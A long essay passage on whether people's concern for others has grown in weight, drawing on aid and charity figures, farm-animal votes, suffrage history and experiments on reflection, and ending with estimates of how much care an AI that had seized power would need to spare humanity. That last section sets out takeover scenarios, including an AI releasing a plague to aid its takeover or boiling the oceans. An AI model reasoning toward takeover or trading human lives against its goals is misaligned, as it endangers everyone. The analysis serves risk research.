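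Concern for foreigners has spread widely since then. Before the Second World War hardly any government gave regular aid to poor countries that it didn't rule, and now every rich democracy does. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income. *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the members of its committee of main donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined income. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target, and Norway gave the largest share, 1.03 percent.

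Total aid was 0.34 percent of donors' income in 2024 (OECD, 2026). In 2025 it fell by 23.1 percent in real terms, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three quarters of the fall, but 26 of the 34 donors gave less than the year before. Donor economies grew by about 1.7 percent, so donors had not become poorer, though several governments were short of money. The OECD projects a further fall of 5.8 percent in 2026.

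Even 0.26 percent overstates what donors give up for poor people abroad. They spent 13 percent of that money on refugees in their own countries. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donors and EU institutions, much of it in loans, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. European governments may well care about Ukrainians, but they also have an interest in how the war ends.

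In the early 1960s, donor countries gave about half a percent of their income in aid, roughly twice the present share. The OECD has changed its accounting since then, but not by enough to explain the difference. Donors are now several times richer, and vaccines and bed nets have made it cheaper to save a life, so if their concern had gained weight, they should be giving a larger share.

Aid is an imperfect measure of what citizens want. During the Cold War, governments used it to win allies, so the higher figures of the 1960s may reflect strategy more than compassion. Voters also misjudge its size. When the Kaiser Family Foundation polled Americans in the 2010s, their average guess was that foreign aid took about a quarter of the federal budget, but the true figure was around 1 percent. Someone who believes the figure is 25 percent and wants it cut to 10 may therefore care more about foreigners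 than the government does. A new government can also halve a country's aid in a year without a comparable change in public feeling.

### American charity

Private donations avoid some of these problems because they are voluntary. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) reports the first total above $600 billion, up 3 percent after inflation. *The Giving USA 2026 Report Deserves a Closer Look* (Stanczykiewicz, 2026) attributes part of the increase to strong financial markets, since households that feel richer tend to give more.

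Nonprofit Quarterly found that charitable giving had stayed at around 2 percent of GDP for five decades, and the 2025 total is again about 2 percent. The economist John List told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that giving had grown because incomes had, not because donors were handing over a "larger share of wallet". Fundraisers have tried for years to raise the percentage, with little success.

When incomes are rising, giving a constant share doesn't by itself show that people care more about others. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and gives 2 percent, or $800. Years later she earns $80,000, adjusted for inflation, and gives $1,600. If an extra dollar is worth about half as much to her at the higher income, she gives up no more well-being than before, and her gift buys twice as much help. Her behaviour gives no sign of a higher *w*. It might even suggest a lower one, since she hasn't chosen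 to sacrifice more now that the same sacrifice does twice as much good, although she may simply be following a customary percentage.

Donors have changed which causes they support more than how much they give. Religious organisations received over half of American donations in the early 1980s but about a quarter in 2025. Giving USA puts gifts for international affairs at $33 billion, or 5 percent of the total, and gifts for the environment and animals at nearly $25 billion, or 4 percent. This roughly fits pooled concern, in which new causes take a larger share of a total that hardly grows relative to income. But a church may run a food bank or a hospital abroad, so a smaller share for religion does not necessarily mean more money goes to distant people.

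### Farmed animals

The gap between belief and sacrifice is widest for farmed animals, which most Americans believe feel pain but still eat. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that people slaughtered roughly 8 billion land animals for food in 1961 and now slaughter more than 80 billion a year. The human population has nearly tripled in that time, so the number slaughtered per person is almost four times as high.

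Most of the increase is in chickens, which are small, so a family that switches from beef to chicken eats many more animals for the same amount of meat. Meat also became cheaper and people became richer. The increase therefore doesn't mean that people care a quarter as much about animals as their grandparents did. But if concern for animals had gained much weight, it should have offset some of the increase.

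Voters have been more generous to farm animals than shoppers have. In 2016, about 78 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens and on some other products from closely confined animals, and in 2018 about 63 percent of California voters approved a similar law. At the time, fewer than one in five of the country's laying hens lived outside cages, mainly because most shoppers bought the cheaper eggs.

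The laws cost voters very little. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk studied earlier Californian rules that gave hens more space, and estimated that egg prices rose by about a third at first but were only about 9 percent higher after nearly two years, which would be something like two cents an egg. An American eats roughly 280 eggs a year, about as many as one hen lays, so a voter who accepted the extra two cents was agreeing to pay between five and six dollars a year to get one hen out of a cage.

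Even that sum may overstate how much weight voters gave to hens. One vote almost never decides a referendum, so a person can vote for the hens, feel good about it and expect eggs to cost the same however they vote. But a shopper who pays extra alone helps only a few birds, while a law that makes everyone pay helps millions. Someone might refuse to pay extra alone and still support the law without being a hypocrite.

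Support drops when a proposal would cost people more. In 2022 about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a plan to end factory farming. The plan would also have applied to imported food, and opponents said it would make food much more expensive. In 2024 about 85 percent of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms, many of which belonged to local families. Both proposals also raised other worries, including jobs and the survival of local farms. Still, many people who will pay a few dollars a year to help hens evidently won't pay much more.

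### Women's emancipation

Women's emancipation, as Ruiz observes, mostly raised the standing of people who were already within the circle of moral concern. It also required men to give up power, since each man's share of the vote fell by about half once women could vote.

But women did much of the work of winning the vote themselves. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Nearly 32,000 women signed that year's petition, almost a quarter of the country's adult women of European descent. In Britain, John Stuart Mill asked the House of Commons in 1867 to give women the vote, and it refused by 196 votes to 73. His arguments were no better in 1918, when most women over thirty gained the vote, but by then women had organised for half a century, suffragettes had been imprisoned more than a thousand times, and the country had depended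 on women's labour during a war.

The economist Grant Miller studied what women's power added to men's concern by comparing American states before and after they gave women the vote, which they did in different years. Soon after the change, local spending on public health rose by about a third, and child deaths fell by between 8 and 15 percent. Campaigners had gone door to door to promote hygiene, and politicians now wanted women's votes. If these gains had come from men's growing concern for mothers and children, they should have started before women could vote.

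Men still had to agree to the change, and some may have had selfish or family reasons. Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt argued in 2009 that a nineteenth-century man wanted power over his own wife but wanted his daughters to have rights against their husbands. As education became more valuable, he had more reason to protect his daughters and grandchildren, because mothers with more power would invest more in their children's schooling. In this account, men share power because they already care about their own descendants, not because they have come to care more about women in general.

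Switzerland comes closer to a clean test, because its men voted twice on almost the same question. In 1959 two thirds of them refused to let women vote in national elections, and in 1971 two thirds agreed. Women could not vote in either referendum, and men stood to lose the same amount of power each time. Between the two referendums, however, several cantons gave women the vote, so men could see that little harm followed, and in 1969 women marched on the capital. Some men may have come to give women's interests more weight against their own. They may equally have stopped believing that politics was unsuitable for women, which would have changed what they thought women had to gain.

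Women could press their case because they lived with the people they needed to persuade, could strike and march, and eventually could vote. Chickens can do none of this, and people in poor countries have almost no way to punish a foreign government that cuts their aid.

### Wealth, security and institutions

Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, doubts that ethical insight has done much to widen the moral circle. He thinks people have mostly weighed practical advantages and drawbacks, and that more principled altruism has contributed only modestly. His main example is chickens. People seem well aware that factory farming raises ethical problems, but what they do about it depends mostly on cost. It seems to him that greater intelligence hasn't made humans treat animals such as cats and chickens any better, while greater wealth has improved their treatment slightly.

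The cage-free votes fit McCluskey's view well. So does the rise in donations, since Americans gave more as they got richer without giving a larger share of their income. But wealth has also helped people buy far more chicken, so its overall effect on chickens has probably been bad. Britain's campaign against the slave trade is hard to reconcile with his view, because the country gave up a profitable business at its peak. He offers his view as an impression and does not try to measure how much each cause contributed.

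Buchanan and Powell also think that circumstances matter a lot, but they give moral reasoning a larger part. They call inclusive morality, which extends moral standing beyond one's own group, a luxury good. They mean that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved, such as disease, scarcity and attacks by hostile groups. People may become less inclusive again if those conditions return, or if they falsely believe that they have. A politician who convinces voters that foreigners carry disease might therefore undo some of the gains even in a rich and healthy country.

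Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they grow richer. Neither American charity nor foreign aid fits that definition, since charity's share has stayed the same and foreign aid's has fallen. Safety and wealth may well widen people's concern by letting them stop hating or fearing outsiders, but giving up more for outsiders seems to need something else. Britain's parliament abolished the slave trade in the middle of a long war, which suggests that harsh conditions don't always prevent moral acts that require sacrifice.

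The philosopher Hanno Sauer thinks Buchanan and Powell's view undermines itself. They argued against evolutionary conservatives, who hold that human nature tightly limits how inclusive people can become. Sauer replies that if people stay inclusive only in comfortable conditions, the conservatives were right about human nature. He looks instead to institutions, which can produce good behaviour that human psychology would not produce by itself.

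Suppose each of a million citizens would give $50 to feed refugees if everyone else did too, but would give nothing alone because one person's $50 makes no visible difference. A $50 tax would raise $50 million without strengthening anyone's concern for refugees. It would also take the money in advance, so nobody would have to resist the temptation to keep it each month. The British sugar duties and the cage-free laws worked in a similar way.

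Institutions of this kind can do great good, but somebody has to care enough to create them, as the Dissenters did, and later voters or governments can abolish them. The United States had given aid through a permanent agency since 1961, but in 2025 the government dismantled it in less than a year. If the sacrifice had come mainly from weighty concern among citizens, private donors should have replaced much of the missing money. But American gifts for international affairs grew by only 1.4 percent after inflation that year.

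### Beings that lost standing

The record looks less encouraging once it includes losses. Gwern points out that ancient people gave a great deal to gods, sacred animals and the dead. Families fed their ancestors and protected their tombs, and rich people left money for prayers meant to continue forever. Modern courts restrict bequests of that kind, and Europeans once ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint. The standing of infants and fetuses has both risen and fallen over time.

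Many of these losses come from changed beliefs about facts. Someone who stops sacrificing oxen to Apollo because he no longer thinks Apollo exists hasn't become less generous. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who made the same point about witches by saying that a man isn't humane for putting away his mousetraps if he believes there are no mice in the house. Apparent gains can also come from something other than greater concern. Gwern suggests that the United States no longer executes traitors mainly because it is now so secure that traitors can do it little harm. In that case mercy has become less risky, and Americans may be no more merciful than before.

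Some losses are harder to excuse in this way. The Book of Acts describes early Christians who sold their land and houses and gave the proceeds to the needy among them. It also describes a couple, Ananias and Sapphira, who secretly kept part of the money and fell down dead. Christians still read the story, but hardly any of them live like this or think they must. If the account is even roughly accurate, concern for fellow believers lost a great deal of weight while its scope stayed the same or widened. However, the first Christians may have been an unusually committed group, and many of them expected the world to end soon, which made it much easier to give up property.

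Prisoners are clearly real, and Gwern doubts that they are better off than prisoners in the past. He quotes an estimate that at least 50,000 American men wake up in solitary confinement every day, and a Justice Department figure of 216,000 people sexually abused in detention in 2008. A sentence of twenty lashes was cruel, but it was carried out in front of spectators, who could count the lashes. McCluskey adds the milder case of parents, who during his lifetime have come to restrict how far children may wander, as though the children were zoo animals whose keepers care more about safety than happiness. These parents may be giving up more for their children than earlier parents did, without making the children happier.

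The table sets out what changed in each of the main cases.

| Case | Scope or gradient | Price, wealth and power | What people gave up | Evidence of a gain in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the slave trade | Most Britons condemned slavery before the campaign began | Price high; Britain richer; abolitionists gained votes in 1832 | Perhaps 1.8 percent of national income a year | Fairly good for a committed minority, weaker for the public |
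| Foreign aid | Wider: regular aid to foreigners became normal | Donors much richer; saving lives cheaper | About 0.5 percent of income in the early 1960s, 0.26 percent in 2025 | None |
| American charity | Religion's share fell and other causes gained | Donors much richer | About 2 percent of GDP for decades | None |
| Farmed animals | Most people believe the animals feel pain | Cage-free eggs cost about two cents more each | A few dollars a year per voter, while slaughter rose tenfold | Very little |
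| Women's emancipation | Women counted for more within the circle | Women organised and gained power | Men's monopoly of the vote | Unclear |
| Gods and ancestors | Many lost standing | Beliefs about the facts changed | Far less than in ancient times | None; weight may have fallen |

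## What experiments on reflection show

Historical evidence can't isolate the effect of reflection. The Britons who campaigned against the slave trade had thought hard about it, but they had also heard sermons and lost a war, and some later gained the vote. In an experiment, researchers can randomly give some people an argument or extra time to think, and compare them with people who got neither. But few of these experiments last more than an hour or put more than a few dollars at stake. To detect a change in how much weight participants give others' interests relative to their own, they must also let participants keep whatever they don't give away.

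### Ten seconds to decide

The best-known experiments on thinking and generosity used a game for four strangers. Each player gets the same sum, such as $4, and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. A player who puts in a dollar gets 50 cents back, so they give up 50 cents and the other three gain $1.50 in total. By the formula, players should contribute if their *w* × *g* for the others is above a third. The game therefore measures something close to weight, although players may also contribute because they expect the others to, or because they have misunderstood the rules.

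David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies with economic games in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). People who decided within ten seconds contributed an average of 67 percent of their money, and slower ones contributed 53 percent, according to Medical Xpress (2012). In two of the studies, the researchers told some players to hurry and others to wait. They concluded that people tend to cooperate by intuition and that reflection makes them more selfish. If that were right, reflection would have the opposite effect from the one assumed in premise 2 of the hopeful argument, at least over short periods.

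The result did not replicate well. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of the studies with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories. Players who had to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than players who had to wait, whereas in the original data they had contributed 8.6 points more.

The original analysis left out everyone who missed the deadline, which can create a difference between the groups even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose half of all people are naturally quick and give 70 percent, and the other half are slow and give 50 percent. The hurried group and the waiting group would then both average 60 percent. If the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group but keep them in the waiting group, the hurried group's average rises to 70 percent, although hurrying hasn't changed how much anyone gives. When Bouwmeester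 and colleagues dropped the players who ignored the time limits, they also found a gap of about ten points.

Including every participant in the analysis also has a drawback. About two thirds of the players under time pressure in the replication took longer than ten seconds, so it was a weak test of haste. But when other researchers pooled 82 experiments on cooperation, they didn't find larger effects in those where more people had followed the instructions. Prompting intuition raised contributions by about 2 percentage points overall, and most of that came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those six, the effect was 1 point, which could easily be chance. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, warns that people given such an instruction may just do what they think an emotional person would do.

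Giving money away is a simpler test of how much weight people give to others, because the giver gets nothing back. A pooled analysis covered 60 experiments in which 12,574 people divided real money between themselves and a stranger or a charity. On average, prompting people to rely on intuition had practically no effect on how much they gave. Only 13 experiments found a clear effect, with intuition making people more selfish in eight and more generous in five.

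Ten seconds may also be too long to catch a first reaction. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, put people under much greater time pressure and found that their first reactions tended to be selfish, and that cooperation appeared only after a little thought. In the seven studies in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, participants chose quickly while holding something else in memory, then had unlimited time to reconsider. Most kept to their first choice, whether selfish or generous.

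The effect might differ from person to person. In *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues pooled data on 5,232 people. Slower choices were associated with more cooperation among people who usually put their own interests first, and with less among people who usually consider others. But people may take longer when they choose against their usual inclination, in which case a slow answer indicates hesitation rather than reflection.

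Extra seconds therefore don't seem to reliably raise or lower the weight players give to others. This is not very surprising, since a player who waits ten seconds hasn't learned anything or heard an argument, and may not spend the time thinking about the decision.

### One child or millions

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. Half of each group had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to one specific victim than to statistics.

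The lesson made people treat Rokia and the millions alike, but by giving less to Rokia. In a later experiment, described in *Thinking, good and bad?* (2022), Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues asked 245 Israeli students to promise part of a possible raffle prize of about $30 to one child with cancer or to a group of eight. Some decided straight away, while others had to think it over first.

| | Average gift for one child | Average gift for many |
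|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Small and colleagues, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Moche and colleagues, no instruction to think | 65 shekels | 39 shekels |
| Moche and colleagues, after thinking | 47 shekels | 52 shekels |

The Americans evened out their gifts almost entirely by giving less to the single child, so their average gift fell from $2.00 to $1.31. The Israelis came closer to balancing smaller gifts to the single child with larger gifts to the group. Moche and colleagues conclude that thinking made people less willing to help overall, because the rise in gifts to the group could have been chance and the fall in gifts to the single child probably wasn't. But the average gift across both appeals fell only from about 52 shekels to 49. In a larger Swedish sample of 655 people, thinking again removed the preference for the single child, mainly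 by lowering gifts to that child.

Small and colleagues got similar results in other ways. People gave less to Rokia when they saw the statistics next to her picture. They also gave less when they had just calculated how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. The arithmetic had no bearing on whether to help her, but it may have put people in a calculating mood and made them rely less on the sympathy her picture aroused.

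In both experiments, people could give money or keep it, so the results bear on weight as well as gradient. They suggest that reflection can flatten the gradient while weight stays the same or falls, which fits the earlier point that consistency doesn't determine how much people care. Small and colleagues don't think reflection must always have this effect. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues on public subsidies for AIDS patients. Liberals who were distracted gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness, but liberals who had time to think helped those patients as much as the others. Here reflection evened out the help by raising it, though the money was taxpayers' rather than the participants' own.

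The preference that these experiments tried to correct may hardly exist. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and his colleagues repeated the work on Rokia with about a thousand Americans. They found no tendency to give more to one identified victim, and no effect of the lesson. FORRT's replication database lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Maier's replication used imaginary donations, whereas the original participants had five real dollar bills in front of them. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals for one victim and for many. Researchers who repeated Kogut and Ritov's study of sick children with 1,835 Americans found no difference either.

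If people give as much to the millions as to Rokia, a lesson about favouring Rokia has nothing to correct, so these failures tell us little about what reflection does to a real preference. The preference for one's own group is more robust. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) tested 1,403 Americans and found that they favoured their own group by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

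*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, one of the failed attempts, also found that details about a particular victim made people feel more but didn't reliably make them give more. Evidently, a stronger feeling doesn't always carry more weight in what people decide to do.

### Arguments for charity and against meat

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman organised a contest to find an argument that would make people give to charity. Participants read a text, learned that they had a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, and said how much of it they would donate if they won. Those who read the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, promised about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for those who read an unrelated text.

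The winning argument concerned trachoma, an eye infection that blinds people in poor countries. It can be summarised in four steps:

1. A donation of $25 can prevent someone from going blind.
2. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more, if they could, to save their own child's sight.
3. A poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as your own child's.
4. So it is good to give the $25.

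The argument is clever partly because it doesn't require anyone to care more about strangers than they did before, provided they already care a thousandth as much as they do about their own children. The facts in step 1 may account for most of its effect, by showing people how little it costs to help. The extra $1.40 is evidence that an argument can increase giving, but it is better evidence of a lower perceived price than of a higher *w*. Since participants had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, the average extra sacrifice was 14 cents.

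Other arguments have had mixed results. Lindauer, Singer and several psychologists reported in 2020 that a version of the drowning-child argument raised donations about as much as a picture of a needy child. But in four experiments by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May, philosophical arguments alone had no clear effect, while a story about a child helped by charity raised donations by about a dollar out of ten.

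Meat is a better subject for testing behaviour, because universities keep records of what students buy. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment with about 1,300 students in large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. They randomly assigned discussion groups to read and discuss an argument for either vegetarianism or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 29 percent of the others. Campus food receipts for nearly 500 students showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among those who had discussed it and stayed at 52 percent among the others.

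In a follow-up with 730 students, all of whom read the argument against meat, the share fell from 30 to 23 percent. It stayed the same in a comparison group that had not had the lesson.

These students changed what they bought when nobody seemed to be watching, which most experiments can't show. It is less clear whether they came to give animals' interests more weight. A student who learns how factory farms work may raise their estimate of how much a chicken suffers, or their *g* for chickens, without giving up more for others in general. The sacrifice was also small, since a bean burrito costs about as much as a beef one and some students like it nearly as well.

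The receipts covered only some weeks after the class. Andrew Jalil and his colleagues followed students at another Californian college for three years after a single talk about how meat affects the climate and health. Those who had heard it were still buying less meat, but they could have been doing so partly for their own sake.

### Choosing from behind a veil

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that we judge the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position we will hold in it. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman turned this into an exercise and tested it in 2019, in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. In one, a hospital can save nine earthquake victims by taking oxygen from a patient, who will then die. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people, and said what they would want the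 hospital to do. They then judged whether moving the oxygen was morally acceptable, and were more likely to say yes than participants who had gone straight to the moral question.

In another experiment, Americans chose whether to give a real $200 donation to an American charity or to an Indian one that would help more people with the same money. After the exercise, somewhat more of them chose the Indian charity.

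The exercise redirected help, but it couldn't have increased anyone's sacrifice, because the $200 belonged to the researchers and participants couldn't keep any of it, so the result concerns the gradient. The exercise also relies on self-interest. Behind the veil, I want the nine to live because I am probably one of them, but once I know I am the patient with the oxygen, I need another motive to give it up.

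During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang and her colleagues came closer to testing whether reflection gives concern for others more weight. They asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger patient, who had more years to live, or to an older one who had arrived first. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the young, but most supported it after imagining that they didn't know their own age. Reasoning overcame a bias in their own favour, at least in what they said. But no ventilator depended on their answers, and agreeing to a policy in a survey is much easier than giving up one's own place in the queue.

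### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Every year some people in the United States give a kidney to a stranger, a sacrifice that researchers could not ask of participants in an experiment. The donors undergo surgery, spend weeks recovering and accept a small risk of death. The neuroscientist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues have studied them for more than a decade.

In 2017 Marsh's group gave 21 donors and 39 comparison participants the social discounting task, in which people choose between money for themselves and money for others at various social distances. Both groups would give up about the same amount for the people closest to them, but the comparison group's generosity fell steeply with distance, while the donors' fell much more slowly. The donors' curve had a lower *k* and much the same *V*, so the task shows a flatter gradient rather than a higher weight. However, nearly everyone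 is generous to the person closest to them when only about $75 is at stake, which leaves little room for a higher weight to appear. The donors' decision to have the operation is better evidence that they give strangers' interests unusual weight.

Marsh's other findings suggest that the donors acted more from feeling than from reasoning. In 2014 her group reported that the right amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to fear, was larger in 19 donors than in 20 comparison participants and reacted more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. Many donors have also told her that they decided almost as soon as they learned they could give a kidney to a stranger. These samples are small, and the donors were scanned only after they had donated, so the scans can't show what they were like before. People may also misjudge how they reached a decision. Still, most donors don't seem to have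 decided through a long chain of argument.

Rand and Ziv Epstein found something similar in 2014 among 51 people who had won medals for risking their lives to save others. Readers of their interviews judged that nearly all of them had acted on intuition. But people who stop to deliberate in an emergency will often be too late to win a medal, so the sample almost guarantees this result. Kidney donors, by contrast, have months of medical tests in which to change their minds, so even if they decided on feeling, their decision survived a good deal of reflection.

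One exception is Zell Kravinsky, a Pennsylvania property investor who had already given away most of his fortune when he gave a kidney to a stranger in 2003. He had read that about one donor in 4,000 dies from the operation, and reasoned that if he refused, he would be valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. In the formula, ignoring the pain and the lost weeks, a *w* × *g* of just over 1/4,000 would be enough. Most people who hear this argument would probably say that they value a stranger more than that, yet they don't donate a kidney. The argument persuaded Kravinsky, but he was already giving on an extraordinary scale, so he probably found in it a new way to act on the weight he already gave to strangers.

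### Training compassion directly

If feeling moves people to make sacrifices, training it might work better than arguing. *Study reveals lasting impact of compassion training on moral expansiveness* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of this idea by James Kirby, April Hoang and Charlie Crimston with 102 parents. Half, chosen at random, attended a two-hour seminar on compassion and received recordings to practise with for two weeks. The rest went on a waiting list. Everyone filled in the Moral Expansiveness Scale before the seminar, then two weeks and three months after it.

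At two weeks, the trained parents' overall scores had risen relative to the waiting list, mainly because they expressed more concern for family and revered people. At three months, their concern had risen for every group on the scale, including animals, stigmatised people and villains. Their average score for the environment rose from 5.69 before the seminar to 7.54.

The trial didn't measure whether their behaviour changed too. Kirby told Dolan that it would have been great to include some behavioural measure. The seminar may have taught the parents which questionnaire answers sound compassionate, and the parents on the waiting list had no comparable activity that might have led them to expect a benefit. The trial is still unusual in finding that concern for family rose alongside concern for strangers. Either a rise in *w* or a general readiness to give higher ratings would produce that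 pattern. Only a choice that required the parents to give something up could distinguish between these explanations.

Two other projects did offer such choices. In 2013 Helen Weng and her colleagues had 41 people practise for half an hour a day for two weeks. About half practised compassion, and the rest practised seeing upsetting events in a less upsetting way. Everyone then watched one player treat another unfairly in an online game, and could spend their own money to make the unfair player share more. The compassion group spent an average of $1.14, compared with 62 cents for the other group.

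The ReSource Project in Germany, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, lasted much longer. About three hundred volunteers trained for up to nine months, in three-month modules. One module cultivated compassion and gratitude, one taught people to observe their own thoughts and understand other people's, and one trained attention. Anne Böckler and her colleagues reported in 2018 that the compassion module made participants more generous in tasks with real money, while the module on understanding thoughts did not.

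This is perhaps the most direct comparison of feeling with thinking, and it favours feeling. But understanding what other people think isn't the same as thinking over one's own values, so the project didn't quite test reflection. Its volunteers also knew they were getting months of mental training, and some may have wanted to show that it had worked.

### Small stakes and short reflection

These experiments suggest that reflection can change whom people think they ought to help and shift help from one recipient to another. Arguments sometimes lead people to give up slightly more, mostly when the sacrifice is small. None shows that reflection alone produced a large, lasting increase in what people would give up for the same beings when helping them was equally demanding.

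These experiments don't rule out that reflection can make concern weightier. Someone who donates $4 rather than $2.50 might or might not also donate $4,000 rather than $2,500, and we can't find out from an experiment with a $10 prize. Much of the evidence on wider concern also comes from questionnaires, on which people can give generous answers without giving any money.

The experiments also rarely separate the weight people give to others' interests from the gradient, which is how quickly that weight falls with social distance. Researchers could do that by giving people the social discounting task before and after they reflect, using real sums of money large enough that giving them up would hurt.

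Most reflection in these studies was also very short, such as fifty minutes in a seminar room, whereas a person might take years to work out what they value. Professional ethicists come closer to reflecting for that long. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields at universities in five American states. In results published in 2014, 60 percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors in other fields. Thirty-seven percent of the ethicists said their last evening meal had included meat from a mammal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the professors in other fields.

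Ethicists differ from other professors in more than how long they have reflected. Some may have gone into ethics because they found it hard to behave well, so without their years of study, ethicists might have eaten more meat. But the gap between ethicists and professors outside philosophy was 41 points in whether they said eating meat was wrong, and only 8 points in whether they reported eating it.

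## How much weight an AI's care would need

Most of the ethicists who ate meat would presumably have stopped if it had meant giving up only a billionth of their dinner. Some researchers think a powerful AI could spare humanity by giving up a similarly tiny share of its resources. If they are right, an AI that cared weakly about humans might leave them alive without ever coming to care more, and human survival would hardly depend on whether reflection can strengthen that care.

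### A price below a billionth

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guesses that an AI in control of the world would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Nearly all of that gain would come from speed. An AI that built factories and power plants as fast as it could would ruin the climate and kill people as a by-product. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down, probably by closer to a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, a delay puts a few distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but a month would make very little difference to the total resources the AI could reach.

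Human economies produce about $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks that most societies would willingly spend far more than that on many things, including the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods that hardly anyone believes in. He puts human kindness at more than a millionth, and an AI that kind would care at least a thousand times as much as it needed to.

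He claims only that there would be enough kindness for a trivial effort on behalf of a weak species, not for a big sacrifice. His example is cows. He says people kill them because it serves some other goal, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small reason. That is only moderately comforting, because wanting to eat beef is evidently a large enough reason.

Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He imagines that AIs with unintended goals have seized effectively all power. If they had no motive to keep humans alive, their industry would eventually kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could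 eventually use. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might use about a trillionth. An AI with very weak care might choose that option, or move everyone into a shelter and boil the oceans anyway.

Both arguments rely on the same comparison. An AI that weighs its options consistently will spare humans if

*s* > *c*

where *s* is the share of the AI's total value that comes from its care for humans, and *c* is the share of that total it would lose by sparing them. Suppose that everything the AI wants adds up to a trillion points, and that human survival accounts for 1,000 of them, so *s* is a billionth. It will spare humans if that costs 100 points, but not if it costs 10,000.

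If the AI's *w* rises tenfold while its concern covers the same beings, a small *s* also rises about tenfold. But this changes what happens to humans only if *c* lies between the old *s* and the new one. For example, if *s* rises from a millionth to a thousandth, the AI will still spare humans if *c* is a billionth and still kill them if *c* is a tenth.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and suffices. The 85 percent includes both AIs that care weakly about humans and AIs that would keep humans alive for a reward from somebody else, such as an alien civilisation they might meet.

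### Where the price rises

The low estimate applies to an AI that has already won, has no rivals and is in no hurry. Greenblatt describes several situations in which one of these conditions fails.

Killing people may help an AI to take over. Suppose success is worth 100 points to it and failure nothing, and that its chance of success is 90 percent if it releases a plague and 89 percent if it doesn't. Releasing the plague then gains it one point on average, so it will hold back only if its care for humans is worth more than one point, a hundredth of the value of success. Care worth a millionth of success would have to grow more than ten thousand times stronger to prevent the plague. Giving that care more weight could therefore decide whether billions of people live. Greenblatt thinks this danger is greatest with weaker AIs, which would find it harder to ensure success without killing anyone.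 He doubts that a very small motive would restrain them, but thinks a large one could.

Rivalry between AIs can also increase how much an AI must give up to spare humans. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. AIs as a group lose almost nothing by delaying a few days, but an AI that delays alone may lose a large share of the world to the others. If it would lose a tenth of its total value by sparing humans, its care for them would have to outweigh that tenth. The AIs could solve this without caring any more about humans, by all agreeing to slow down. Each would then lose very little, much as a tax lets citizens help refugees when none of them would give alone. Soares doubts that there would be a long struggle, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

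An AI might also be impatient. If a year's delay reduces the value of everything it wants by 10 percent, a month's delay reduces it by almost 1 percent, even though the AI loses hardly any galaxies. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would be less dangerous in other ways, because it would have less to gain from a takeover that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans in the meantime.

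| Situation | Share of the AI's total value that its care must exceed |
|---|---|
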